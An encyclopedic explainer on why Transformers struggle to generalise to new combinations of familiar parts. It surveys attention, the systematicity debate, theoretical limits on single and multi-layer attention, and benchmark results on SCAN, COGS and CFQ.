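# How Transformers fail to generalise on relational and object-based reasoning tasks

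## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or patches of an image). It uses a step called attention, which updates each token with information from the others. Nearly all large language models are Transformers, and so are most systems that answer questions about pictures.

Transformers often score very well on data like their training data but fail when familiar objects, relations or operations appear in new combinations. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) gives the example of a model trained only on red cubes and blue spheres, which should be able to handle a blue cube because it has seen both blue objects and cubes. Accuracy on such tests usually drops, sometimes to zero.

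Researchers disagree about how general the failure is and what causes it. Evidence from proofs, experiments on small models and tests of commercial systems is mixed. By 2026 the strongest Transformer-based systems had solved puzzle benchmarks that critics once cited as proof of the failure.

### How attention works

Each token enters an attention step as a vector, a list of numbers. The network multiplies this vector by three learned matrices and so gets three new vectors. The query describes which content should flow to the token, the key describes what kind of content the token holds, and the value is the content itself. If the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens as their rows, the formula is

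$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where d_k is the length of a key vector. For a single token i this amounts to

$$o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j'}\exp(q_i\cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The dot product of query i with key j is a relevance score. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values.

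Suppose the three tokens are "blue", "cube" and "colour?", their keys have length 4, and the query of "colour?" is (2, 0, 0, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| cube | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| colour? | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 0) |

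The output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (0, 0) = (0.67, 0.09). The first coordinate stands for blue, so the output for the token "colour?" is mostly "blue". A Transformer runs several such computations in parallel, passes the result through a small feed-forward network, adds everything to the token's vector, and repeats this over many layers.

If the sequence also contains a red sphere, and "red" has the same key as "blue" because both are colour words, the two get the same weight and the output is an even blend of the two colours. For the output to be the cube's colour, the key of "blue" has to encode that this blue belongs to the cube, and an earlier layer has to put that information there. The formula allows this but does not guarantee it. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) describes keys as roles and values as their fillers, and says that the fillers interfere when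 the keys of different roles overlap.

### Familiar parts, new combinations

Researchers measure generalisation on data held out of training. A test is in-distribution when its data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when the two distributions differ in some way that the experimenter can state. If a model is trained on pictures of red cubes and blue spheres, new pictures of red cubes and blue spheres make an in-distribution test. Pictures of blue cubes make an OOD test, but only because the combination is new, since the model has already seen the colour and the shape separately. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) points out that whether a test counts as OOD always depends on which aspect of the data is being considered.

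Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) defines this precisely for sequences of functions, with a model trained on combinations from a set Ω and tested only on combinations outside it. For example, with two colours and two shapes, if Ω is {red cube, blue sphere}, the test set is {blue cube, red sphere}.

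The weakness of this toy case is that colour and shape always go together in its training data, so "blue things are spheres" is correct on every picture. A rule that is right on the training data but isn't the intended rule is called a shortcut. Adopting one is hard to count as a failure of the model when nothing in the training data contradicts it. Richer designs avoid this problem. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) describes one with two features, in which the model sees the pairs AX, AW and BW and is then tested on BX. Because A occurs with both X and W, the data show that the features don't always go together. Transformers that had learned the pairs in training generalised to BX by a rule. Those that saw the pairs only in their input were equally likely to give BX the label of AX or that of BW, as if they were comparing it with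 each stored example.

Kapl and colleagues controlled for the same worry by giving one model the true properties of every object, so that it had nothing to perceive. It was nearly perfect in-distribution, but it also got notably worse on new combinations when they reduced the variety of training objects, which a failure of vision can't explain.

Transformers can also fail under distribution shifts that don't involve combinations. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, gave Transformers enough noise-free example points from a polynomial to identify it. The models were near-perfect in-distribution but did much worse when the inputs or the type of function changed.

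### Relations, binding and objects

A relation, such as "same as" or "left of", holds between two or more items and means the same thing whatever the items are. If x is larger than y and y is larger than z, then x is larger than z, whatever x, y and z are. Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, stress that "larger than" must be the same element in a thought about a lion and a monkey as in one about $2,000 and $1,000. Otherwise a system could not apply what it learned from one case to the other.

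Binding is keeping track of which property or role belongs to which object. Suppose a scene is equally likely to contain a red square and a blue circle, or a blue square and a red circle. A list of the features present (red, blue, square, circle) is the same in both cases, so it gives zero bits of information about which scene it is, while a list of the objects present gives one bit. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) build their definition on this difference in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. They define the binding information in a model's internal representation Z as I(O; Z), the information that Z carries about which objects are present and absent. They can then subtract whatever the features alone explain.

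Bindings also have to change from one scene to the next. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes the problem as how features combine "in a specific context". The simplest case is a context-sensitive association, a link between two items that holds in one context but not in another. In context 1, item A goes with X and item B goes with Y. In context 2, A goes with Y and B goes with X. Across the whole set, each item goes with X half the time and with Y half the time, so guessing the partner from the item alone gives 50% accuracy. Guessing from the context alone also gives 50%. Predicting the partner requires both the item and the context, so counting how often each item goes with each partner doesn't help.

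One proposed remedy is to build objects into the representation. Most vision models produce a dense representation, a grid of vectors that has one vector for each patch of the image and is not divided into objects. An object-centric representation is a set of vectors, called slots, each meant to represent one object. Researchers usually obtain it with a grouping procedure called slot attention. In experiments by Kapl and colleagues, one dense model represented an image with 256 vectors, while its object-centric counterpart used 7. A preference built into a model's architecture or training, such as this one for dividing images into objects, is called an inductive bias.

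### The argument of 1988

The dispute is older than the Transformer. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not be a theory of the mind. They started from the fact that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. Someone who has memorised a phrase book lacks it, because they can learn any one phrase without the rest.

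If thoughts consist of parts joined by rules, systematicity follows, because anyone who can think "John loves the girl" has the parts and the rule needed to think "the girl loves John". A neural network need not be systematic. Suppose it represents the first thought by switching on one unit for John-as-lover and another for the-girl-as-loved. Neither unit has any connection to the-girl-as-lover, so the network could have the first thought but be unable to have the second. Similarly, a network with only a unit for red cubes and a unit for blue spheres has no way to represent a blue cube.

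Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might implement a symbol system, much as a chip implements a program. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents this as a dilemma in which networks either cannot do what minds do or do it by implementing the symbolic theory they were meant to replace.

Paul Smolensky, who defended networks at the time, conceded that systematicity takes extra work in a network, and proposed achieving it with units that multiply a role vector by a filler vector. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) similarly argues that present-day networks can behave systematically, but not easily.

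Lake and Baroni (2023) give the boldest reply in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a standard Transformer on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own word meanings, so that the skill of combining words carried over from one to the next. On a test language, 25 people gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. The network did so 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers, and 100% when they took its top answer.

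Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, then tested a released version of that network on 100 random instructions in the same test language. The network got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours and got 25 wrong every time. Its training rules had produced outputs of two to eight symbols, and it could not learn a rule that repeats a symbol nine times or one that outputs it once. This is strong evidence against the network's systematicity, but weaker evidence that people differ from it, since nobody tested people on the new instructions.

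Goodale and Mascarenhas also hold that a perfect score would not have met the challenge. A lookup table that lists every sentence of a tiny language behaves perfectly but does not explain why the language's speakers always know all of them. Like *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), they treat systematicity as a property of representations, for which test scores are only indirect evidence.

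### Three claims that people run together

The claim that Transformers cannot do a task may mean that no setting of the weights gives the right answers, that such weights exist but training does not find them, or that the model succeeds only when it can write out intermediate steps. Each of these claims requires different evidence and a different remedy.

Showing that a Transformer cannot represent a solution requires a proof, because failed training runs do not rule out weights that would work. One set of working weights is enough to refute the claim. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that such claims concern one network of fixed size and inputs of every length, because a large enough network could memorise the answers for any single length. The proofs also rely on assumptions about numerical precision and often on unproved conjectures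 in complexity theory.

Experiments in which the researcher controls the data can test whether training finds a solution. Altabaa and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch on a range of tasks. One task, parity, was to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. On strings of 8 bits, with 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data itself was between 49.7% and 59.1%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Another task required a chain of look-ups, each depending on the result of the one before. Transformers can express a solution to this task, but with two look-ups training succeeded only on the shortest inputs, and with three it never succeeded.

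Failing to fit the training data is different from fitting it with the wrong rule. Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, asked models of about a million parameters for the path to the deepest point in a string of nested brackets. After training on a single nesting depth, the models scored 99.8% on new strings of that depth and 0.0% at other depths. Training on a variety of depths greatly improved accuracy, at least on held-out depths between the trained ones. Training data matters for graphs too. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that a Transformer can compute which points of a graph connect, and finds that it learns the correct algorithm when it has enough layers to handle most of the training graphs, and otherwise learns a shortcut. So a negative result from training applies to the data, budget and design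 that the researchers tried, and to little beyond them.

To test whether writing out steps helps, researchers compare a direct model, which gives only the final answer, with a step-by-step model, which writes intermediate results first, on the same task. When Valle and Reid held out a middle range of depths, the direct model scored 80.5% and the step-by-step model 98.0%. Replacing the content of the steps with dots cut the score to 4.3%, so the extra length alone did not explain the gain. However, the step-by-step model did worse than the direct model, at 21.6% against 39.6%, when the smallest depths were held out, which called for many more steps than any training example had shown.

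Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, points out that a Transformer with suitable weights can simulate any computer program if it is allowed to write enough steps, but that there is a proved limit on what it can learn and then extend to ever longer inputs. If a standard conjecture holds, evaluating arbitrarily nested formulas is beyond that limit. The result concerns inputs of unbounded length, so it does not rule out success at every length a practical test would use.

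Looking inside a trained model can show whether it follows the intended rule or a shortcut that gives the same answers on the test set, but only for that model. Results from released systems are the hardest to interpret. Outsiders rarely know the training data, so they cannot be sure that a combination is new, and the harness (the software that decides what a model remembers and which tools it can use) may account for part of the result. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of the tasks that Altabaa and colleagues set when its reasoning was switched on. With reasoning off, all five released models they tested failed on long inputs at finding the majority symbol in a list and at looking up an item by its position, although the researchers' own small Transformers had learned both tasks from scratch.

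## What has been proved about Transformers and relations

### Applying a relation to new symbols

A Transformer can learn a relation from examples and then apply it to symbols that never appeared in training. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) proved this for a family of problems called template tasks. A template is a string in which some positions are wildcards, written as Greek letters, and every template has a label. The simplest task has the templates αα, with label +1, and αβ, with label −1. Replacing each wildcard with a different symbol gives training strings such as AA (+1), BB (+1) and AB (−1). The test strings use other symbols, so a model can't pass by memorising the training strings. It has to label CC as +1 and CD as −1 without having seen C or D.

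Templates can also contain fixed text. In one task, a program sets one variable to 1 and another to −1 and prints one of them, and the test programs use new variable names. Word problems also fit the format. For example, the answer to "If α gives β 5 γ, how many γ does β have?" is 5 whoever α and β are.

Fully connected networks, which have no attention and feed every input to every unit of the next layer, fail on these tasks however much data they are trained on. Such a network has separate inputs for "C in position 2" and "D in position 2". Neither is ever active in training, so swapping them would leave every training example unchanged, and training treats them the same way. Over random starting weights, the network is therefore exactly as likely to give any particular answer to CC as to CD. The right answers are +1 and −1, so it can't be reliable on both.

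Attention avoids this because it compares tokens with each other. Even when the weights are random, two copies of the same symbol get similar attention scores (only their positions differ), while two different symbols get unrelated scores. So αα strings produce one pattern of attention weights and αβ strings another, whatever the symbols are. The theorem bounds the error on any string x that matches a template z:

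$$|\hat f(x)-f_*(z)|\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

Here f̂(x) is the model's output, f\*(z) is the template's label, n is the number of training examples, δ is roughly the chance that the bound fails, and C is a constant that depends on the task. The diversity ρ is high when no symbol fills the wildcards often. For example, if the most common symbol appears in 1% of a template's examples, ρ is 100. More examples shrink only the first term. Halving the second term requires four times the diversity, so the bound gives no guarantee for a very large dataset with few symbols.

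The theorem describes learning in a very simplified Transformer. The network has one layer and infinite width, and training changes only its last step, leaving all other weights random. The theorem therefore doesn't cover depth, written steps, pretraining or training of the attention weights. It also covers only templates that occurred in training, so it guarantees that "same" carries over to new symbols but doesn't cover new combinations of relations.

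The guarantee also requires labels that are numbers. If the label is a symbol, the simplest task is copying, where the template α has the label α. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that the improvement in loss on an unseen symbol at the start of training shrinks towards zero as the network's vectors are given more dimensions. In their experiments, larger models copied unseen symbols worse. The proof covers only the earliest phase of training in a network with a single attention layer, so it doesn't show that longer training would fail.

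Their remedy adds two trainable numbers, a and b, to each attention head (one of the parallel attention computations in a layer). In matrix form a head computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(XW_KW_Q^{\top}X^{\top}\right)XW_VW_O^{\top}$$

where the rows of X are the token vectors. The change replaces W_K W_Qᵀ with W_K W_Qᵀ + aI, and W_V W_Oᵀ with W_V W_Oᵀ + bI, where I is the identity matrix. The a term adds a multiple of XXᵀ to the scores, which directly measures how alike two tokens are. The b term lets the head pass a token's content on unchanged, which makes copying easy. On template tasks the modified models needed about a tenth of the data. Adding the 288 extra numbers to GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, also improved its prediction of Wikipedia text slightly: perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on one dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on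 another. Some heads in the ordinary pretrained GPT-2 already had a strong diagonal like the one that aI adds, and the pretrained model learned a template task better than a randomly initialised one. So pretraining on text may supply part of the missing inductive bias.

### The birthday of Frédéric's mother

Deciding whether two symbols are the same takes one comparison, but some relational questions need the result of one look-up before the next can begin. To give the birthday of Frédéric's mother, a model has to find out who his mother is and then look up her birthday. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single attention layer of bounded size can't do this reliably when the lists of mothers and birthdays are long.

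Suppose that a prompt lists the mothers of n people, then the birthdays of n mothers, and then asks for the birthday of Frédéric's mother. The proof divides this prompt among three people who all know the question. Faye has the list of birthdays, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has to answer. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace can send as much as she likes, so she tells him that the mother is Justyna. Faye hasn't seen Grace's list, so her message has to let Xavier work out the birthday of any mother who could be Frédéric's.

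With 4 mothers and 4 possible dates, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible lists of birthdays, and telling them apart takes 8 bits. If Faye can send only 7 bits, she has 128 messages for 256 lists, so at least two lists share a message. Those two lists differ on some mother's birthday, and if Xavier is asked about her, he will be wrong for one of the lists. For n mothers and n dates there are nⁿ lists, and Faye needs n log₂ n bits.

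An attention layer gives Faye a way to send her message, but a narrow one. The output at the token "Frédéric" is a weighted sum of values divided by a sum of weights. Faye's tokens add d numbers to the top of that fraction and one number to the bottom, where d is the length of a value vector. If each number has p bits and the layer has H heads, then everything Xavier learns from the list of birthdays fits into H(d+1)p bits. The layer must therefore make mistakes whenever

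$$H(d+1)p<n\log_2 n$$

If a layer carries R fewer bits than a list of n birthdays requires, its chance of a wrong answer over random lists and questions is at least R/(3n log₂ n). A layer with 12 heads, value vectors of length 64 and 16-bit numbers carries 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits. A list of 1,000 birthdays requires about 9,970 bits, so the theorem gives no minimum error rate. A list of 2,000 requires about 21,930, so the layer must get at least 14% of questions wrong on average.

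This result concerns what a layer can represent, so no amount of training can get around it. It applies only to a single layer that answers immediately from lists in the prompt. Facts stored in a model's weights are a different case, which researchers have studied through two-hop experiments. Peng and colleagues also point out that finding the mother matters little to the proof, since the proof puts no limit on Grace's message. The hard part is looking something up when the token that must answer doesn't yet hold the thing to look up.

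Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, isolate this difficulty in a simpler task. The input is a row of n bits and a position i, and the output is the i-th bit. If i comes last, one small attention layer is enough, because the last token can use i as its query. If i comes first and a separate end token must give the answer, one small layer can't do it but two can. The proof holds even with infinite precision, and in experiments on rows of 64 bits, one-layer Transformers never learned the version with i first. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) had already removed the limit on precision from the composition result, so raising p doesn't get around it. The remaining option within one layer of standard attention is to make the layer much bigger.

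Another option is to change the attention formula. The same paper proposes Strassen attention, which composes two functions in one layer of constant size. *Poly-attention* (2026) proves that one layer of Strassen attention needs a number of heads nearly proportional to n to compose three functions, and offers a more general formula in which a single head can compose any fixed number. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) instead builds a block that performs several look-ups in a row. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

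Writing out intermediate steps also helps, because once the model has written "Frédéric's mother is Justyna", only one look-up remains. However, Peng and colleagues prove that the number of written steps one small layer needs grows in proportion to the number of functions in the chain.

### Relations among three items

Other relations are hard for a single layer because they hold among three items rather than two. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) compares two tasks on a sequence of N whole numbers. In Match2, the network marks each number that belongs to a pair whose sum is a multiple of M. In Match3, it marks each number that belongs to a group of three whose sum is a multiple of M.

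Let M be 11 and the sequence be 2, 4, 5, 8. No pair sums to a multiple of 11, so Match2 marks nothing. But 2 + 4 + 5 = 11, so Match3 marks the first three numbers and leaves out the 8.

In Match2, the partner of 4 must be 7, so the query of 4 can be set in advance to match the key of 7. One head with vectors of length 3 solves the task for sequences of any length, with only a slow increase in precision as they get longer. In Match3, the number 2 must be matched with two others that sum to 9, and no single key shows whether such a pair exists. Sanford and colleagues proved that one layer fails on long sequences unless the product of its number of heads, vector length and bits of precision grows almost in proportion to the sequence length N. The proof again works by counting the bits that attention can carry between two people who each hold part of the input.

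Like the composition theorem, this result concerns what one layer can represent. Sanford and colleagues doubt that language often requires relations of this kind, because there are usually clues to which words belong in a triple. A subject, verb and object tend to stand close together, and a model can join two of them before adding the third. When two members of the triple are neighbours in the sequence, two small layers suffice, because the first can compute the sum of each neighbouring pair and the second can solve Match2 on those sums. If all three lie within a short window, one layer is enough. For the general task, they conjecture that extra layers don't help unless the network's size grows as a power of N, but nobody has proved this.

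### What extra layers change

With a second layer, a Transformer can find the birthday of Frédéric's mother. The first layer copies "Justyna" into the token that has to answer, and the second uses her name to find the date. *InfoFlow* (2026) proves a similar gap between one-layer and two-layer Transformers on a task where each token must find its most relevant neighbour before the network combines the results.

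*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves that decoder-only Transformers need more layers to compose longer chains of functions. In these models, which include almost all large language models, each token receives information only from earlier ones. The paper constructs a task that composes L functions in sequence. To solve it, a model with L layers needs a size that grows as a power of the prompt length n, while a model with L + 1 layers needs a size that grows only as a power of log n. A small one-layer model can also solve it by writing out L steps.

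This was the first proof of its kind for several layers that didn't rest on an unproved conjecture. But its numbers are far from practice. It rules out L layers only when

$$Hdp\le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so the prompt would have to contain 2²⁵⁶ tokens before the theorem ruled out even a network with Hdp = 2. The theorem therefore shows how depth and size trade off in the limit, but it can't explain why a particular language model fails on a prompt of ordinary length.

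The order of the prompt also matters. If every token can attend to every other, about log L layers are enough, because each entry in one list can look up its result in the next, so one layer can merge neighbouring lists in pairs and halve the chain. Chen and colleagues' proof relies on tokens being unable to attend to later ones. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) describes even proving that two layers with full attention can't compute a key function as far beyond current techniques. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also list decoder-only models with unlimited precision as an open case.

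The known limits on Transformers with several layers and full attention still rest on unproved conjectures. Peng and colleagues consider a list of permitted steps between items and ask whether a path leads from a start to a goal, which is the general form of reasoning along a chain of relations. A program can simulate a fixed number of layers using memory that grows only as the logarithm of the prompt length. If a widely accepted conjecture (L ≠ NL) is true, that is too little memory for the path problem, so no fixed number of layers solves it at every length. The argument does not rule out solving chains shorter than the logarithm of the prompt length, which is about 20 steps for a prompt of a million tokens. It also does not cover models that write out intermediate steps, because the written steps provide extra memory.

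Modern language models have dozens of layers, so none of these theorems explains a failure on a question with two or three look-ups. The theorems also don't show that such a model will succeed, because training may fail to find suitable weights even if they exist, as happened in the look-up experiments of Altabaa and colleagues.

### Which training combinations are enough

Other theorems establish when fitting the training data forces a model to be right about combinations it has never seen. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) defines compositional support, the condition that every part in the test also occurs somewhere in training. Suppose that each colour and each shape has a hidden value, and the correct output for an object is the sum of the two. The numbers below are training examples and the question marks are test cases.

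| | cube | sphere | cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 5 | ? | ? |
| green | ? | 7 | ? |
| blue | ? | ? | 9 |

This training set has compositional support, since each colour and each shape occurs once. Without the blue cone it would not, because blue and cone would never appear. Even with this support, the data don't determine the answers. Red could be worth 1 and cube 4, or red 2 and cube 3, and the value of a red sphere depends on how such sums are split between colour and shape.

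Connected support rules out this ambiguity. It requires that no group of parts occurs only in combination with other members of the same group. In the grid above, red and cube form such an isolated group. Two more training examples join everything together:

| | cube | sphere | cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 5 | 6 | ? |
| green | ? | 7 | 8 |
| blue | ? | ? | 9 |

Red and green now both occur with sphere, and green is worth 1 more than red, so a green cube must be worth 6. The same reasoning determines the values of the other three test cases, even though the individual values of red and cube remain unknown.

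Adding parts together is the simplest way to combine them. The theorem of Wiedemer and colleagues also allows more complicated ways, such as drawing one object in front of another, but has more requirements. The model must have the correct rule for combining parts built in, fit the training data perfectly, and match the true process exactly for at least one starting combination. The training data must also vary enough to reveal each part in full. If one shape always hides the same corner of another, no model can learn what that corner looks like.

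They tested this by having models draw images of two shapes from a description of each shape. In training, one shape stayed the same while the other varied. An ordinary network scored an R² of 0.948 on familiar combinations but −0.500 over all combinations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A network with about as many parameters that drew each shape separately and then overlaid them scored 0.957 on familiar combinations and 0.951 over all combinations. When the training images were so alike that parts of the rear shape never showed, the second network's score over all combinations fell to 0.589. Another version technically violated the visibility condition and still reached 0.979, so the conditions are sufficient but not always necessary.

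The theorem is about what the training data determine, and it assumes that the trained model fits those data. It isn't specific to Transformers, and it doesn't cover language, where a model has to learn both the words and the rule for combining them.

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) provide related support in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*. They studied tasks that each combine a few modules from a fixed pool, and proved that with unlimited data a suitable network can recover the modules, up to a linear transformation, without seeing exponentially many combinations. In their experiments, only networks with a modular architecture generalised to new combinations.

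Two years later, some of the same researchers found that ordinary networks can also generalise to new combinations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained fully connected networks on tasks that each combined 3 of 16 modules. With enough data and units, the networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on combinations held out of training, across six ways of telling the network which modules to use. This kind of network provably fails on unseen symbols, but here every module had appeared in training and only the combinations were new.

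Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a fully connected network can approximate every combination of modules with a number of units that grows in proportion to the number of modules, even though the number of combinations grows exponentially with how many modules each task uses. The theorem shows that this compact general solution exists, but the evidence that training finds it comes only from the experiments, where the networks still needed training data that covered the modules well, including connected support. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* replaces yes-or-no conditions such as connected support with a graded measure, module coverage.

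Data alone can't guarantee that a network will generalise, though, as the two networks that drew shapes show. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for compositional generalisation, with a proof checked by computer. The network's computation must follow the same structure as the task, and each internal representation must hold all the information its part needs from the training data and nothing redundant. These conditions are hard to check in a large Transformer, whose internal structure emerges in training. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, instead measure a trained network. They change one component of the input at a time and record how consistently the internal representations respond. They prove that a more consistent response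 puts a tighter limit on how much worse the network can do on new combinations.

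## Training on language and function sequences, testing on new combinations

Researchers train small models on data they generate themselves, using a grammar or short program that produces every possible example. They hold back some combinations, train a model from random starting weights on the rest, and test it on the ones they held back. Unlike researchers testing a released language model, they know exactly which combinations are new to the model. They also run an in-distribution test to check whether the model has learned the task at all.

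### SCAN and the word "jump"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a data set of simple commands and the actions they call for. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Thirteen words generate 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which predate the Transformer and read a sentence one word at a time. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the others correctly. Training on a random 4% still gave about 93% accuracy.

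In another experiment, "jump" appeared in training only as a one-word command, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every kind of command. Anyone who understands "jump" and "walk twice" can work out "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the new commands right. When "turn left" was the held-out command, the best score was 90.3%. Networks did better on "turn left" because the action LTURN also appeared in the training answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appeared only in the answer to "jump" on its own.

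Lake and Baroni acknowledged that nothing in their training data showed that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They therefore added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of them, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining commands right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. So the network could learn to combine "jump" with other words, but it needed many examples, whereas a learner that applied a rule would have needed very few or none.

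The networks also generalised poorly to longer answers. After training on commands that take up to 22 actions, the best network scored 20.8% on commands that take 24 to 48. When the researchers forced it to produce answers of the right length, the score rose to 60.2%, so part of the difficulty was ending the answer at the right point.

In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't always test the kind of generalisation it was designed for. They reversed the task, so that a model had to recover the command from the actions, and found that success on SCAN did not guarantee success on the reversed task.

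### A hedgehog in a new role

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to ordinary English. A model reads a sentence and writes out its meaning as a logical formula. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the answer is

$$\text{*cake}(x_4);\ \text{hedgehog}(x_1)\ \text{AND}\ \text{eat.agent}(x_2,x_1)\ \text{AND}\ \text{eat.theme}(x_2,x_4)$$

The subscripts are word positions, counted from zero. The formula describes an event in which the hedgehog eats the cake. In the training set, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject. The test includes sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is an object.

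The test set has 21 such cases with 1,000 sentences each. Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer with 9.5 million parameters and two recurrent networks of similar size. All three scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of familiar kinds. On the 21 cases, the Transformer averaged 35% and the recurrent networks averaged 32% and 16%, so the weakness was not limited to Transformers.

Eighteen of the cases put a familiar word into a familiar sentence structure where it hadn't appeared before, as with the hedgehog. In the other three, the structure is new. In one of these, the training sentences attach an extra phrase only to the object, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and the test sentences attach it to the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two involve deeper nesting than the training sentences, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". Accuracy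 on all three was at or near zero. People can understand three to five levels of nesting, but the models almost always failed even at those depths, usually because they ended the answer too early.

A Transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Giving the models 100 examples of each critical word instead of one helped significantly, but only with new words in old structures.

### How much the training recipe matters

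Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, showed that much of the failure on COGS came from the way Kim and Linzen had trained their Transformer. They had used early stopping, which ends training when performance on familiar kinds of example stops improving. Almost any reasonable model soon reaches about 100% on those examples, but accuracy on new combinations keeps rising for much longer. Switching off early stopping in the original code raised accuracy on new combinations from 35% to 65%. Rescaling the vectors that encode words and positions, together with a few smaller changes, raised it to 81%. In the original set-up, merely changing the random seed from 1 to 2 cut accuracy to 2.5%.

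An 81% score doesn't mean the Transformer had learned to handle new structures, because a model that got every case of a new word in an old structure right and every new structure wrong would score 18/21, or 86%.

Csordás and colleagues also changed how the network encodes word order. An absolute encoding labels each token with its place in the sequence, such as 23rd, while a relative encoding records how far apart two tokens are. With absolute positions, a Transformer tends to learn that answers end where they ended in training. On a version of SCAN with training answers of up to 26 actions, a standard Transformer got 30% of the commands with longer answers right. A Transformer with relative positions and the same weights in every layer got 100%.

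The same model scored only 20% on the original split, which has a limit of 22 actions. In that split, 80% of the test commands contain combinations that are missing from training. Relative positions had mostly fixed the model's problem with length, but not its problem with new combinations.

Csordás and colleagues shared weights between layers because an ordinary Transformer has separate weights in each layer, so an operation it learns in an early layer is not available in a later one. If a task chains operations in an order that didn't occur in training, the network may have the operation it needs in the wrong layer. The researchers tested weight sharing on PCFG, a data set of chained list operations such as "reverse copy". Accuracy rose from 72% to 96% on new combinations and from 50% to 85% on longer sequences, but training a standard Transformer for longer had already raised those scores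 to 87% and 65%.

The same changes had mixed effects on CFQ, a data set for translating questions into database queries. On a split that tests queries longer than those in training, accuracy rose from about 66% to 81%. On the splits that use familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations, the average score rose only from 19% to 20%. *-CFQ* (2020) had already examined larger versions of this data set and found that more training data kept reducing errors, but new combinations remained hard at every size.

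Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, compared Transformer designs on twelve data sets and similarly found that some designs generalised much better than earlier work had reported, though some tasks didn't improve. A low score on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence about Transformers in general unless researchers have tried a sensible range of settings. Ordinary validation can't identify the good settings, because good and bad settings score nearly the same on familiar examples.

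### Training on many small languages

Lake and Baroni had suggested a different remedy at the end of the SCAN paper. A network might find the rules that similar tasks share if it learns many of them and is rewarded in training for generalising to the next one. Their 2023 experiment used this idea, now called meta-learning, to train a Transformer that roughly matched people on a new invented language.

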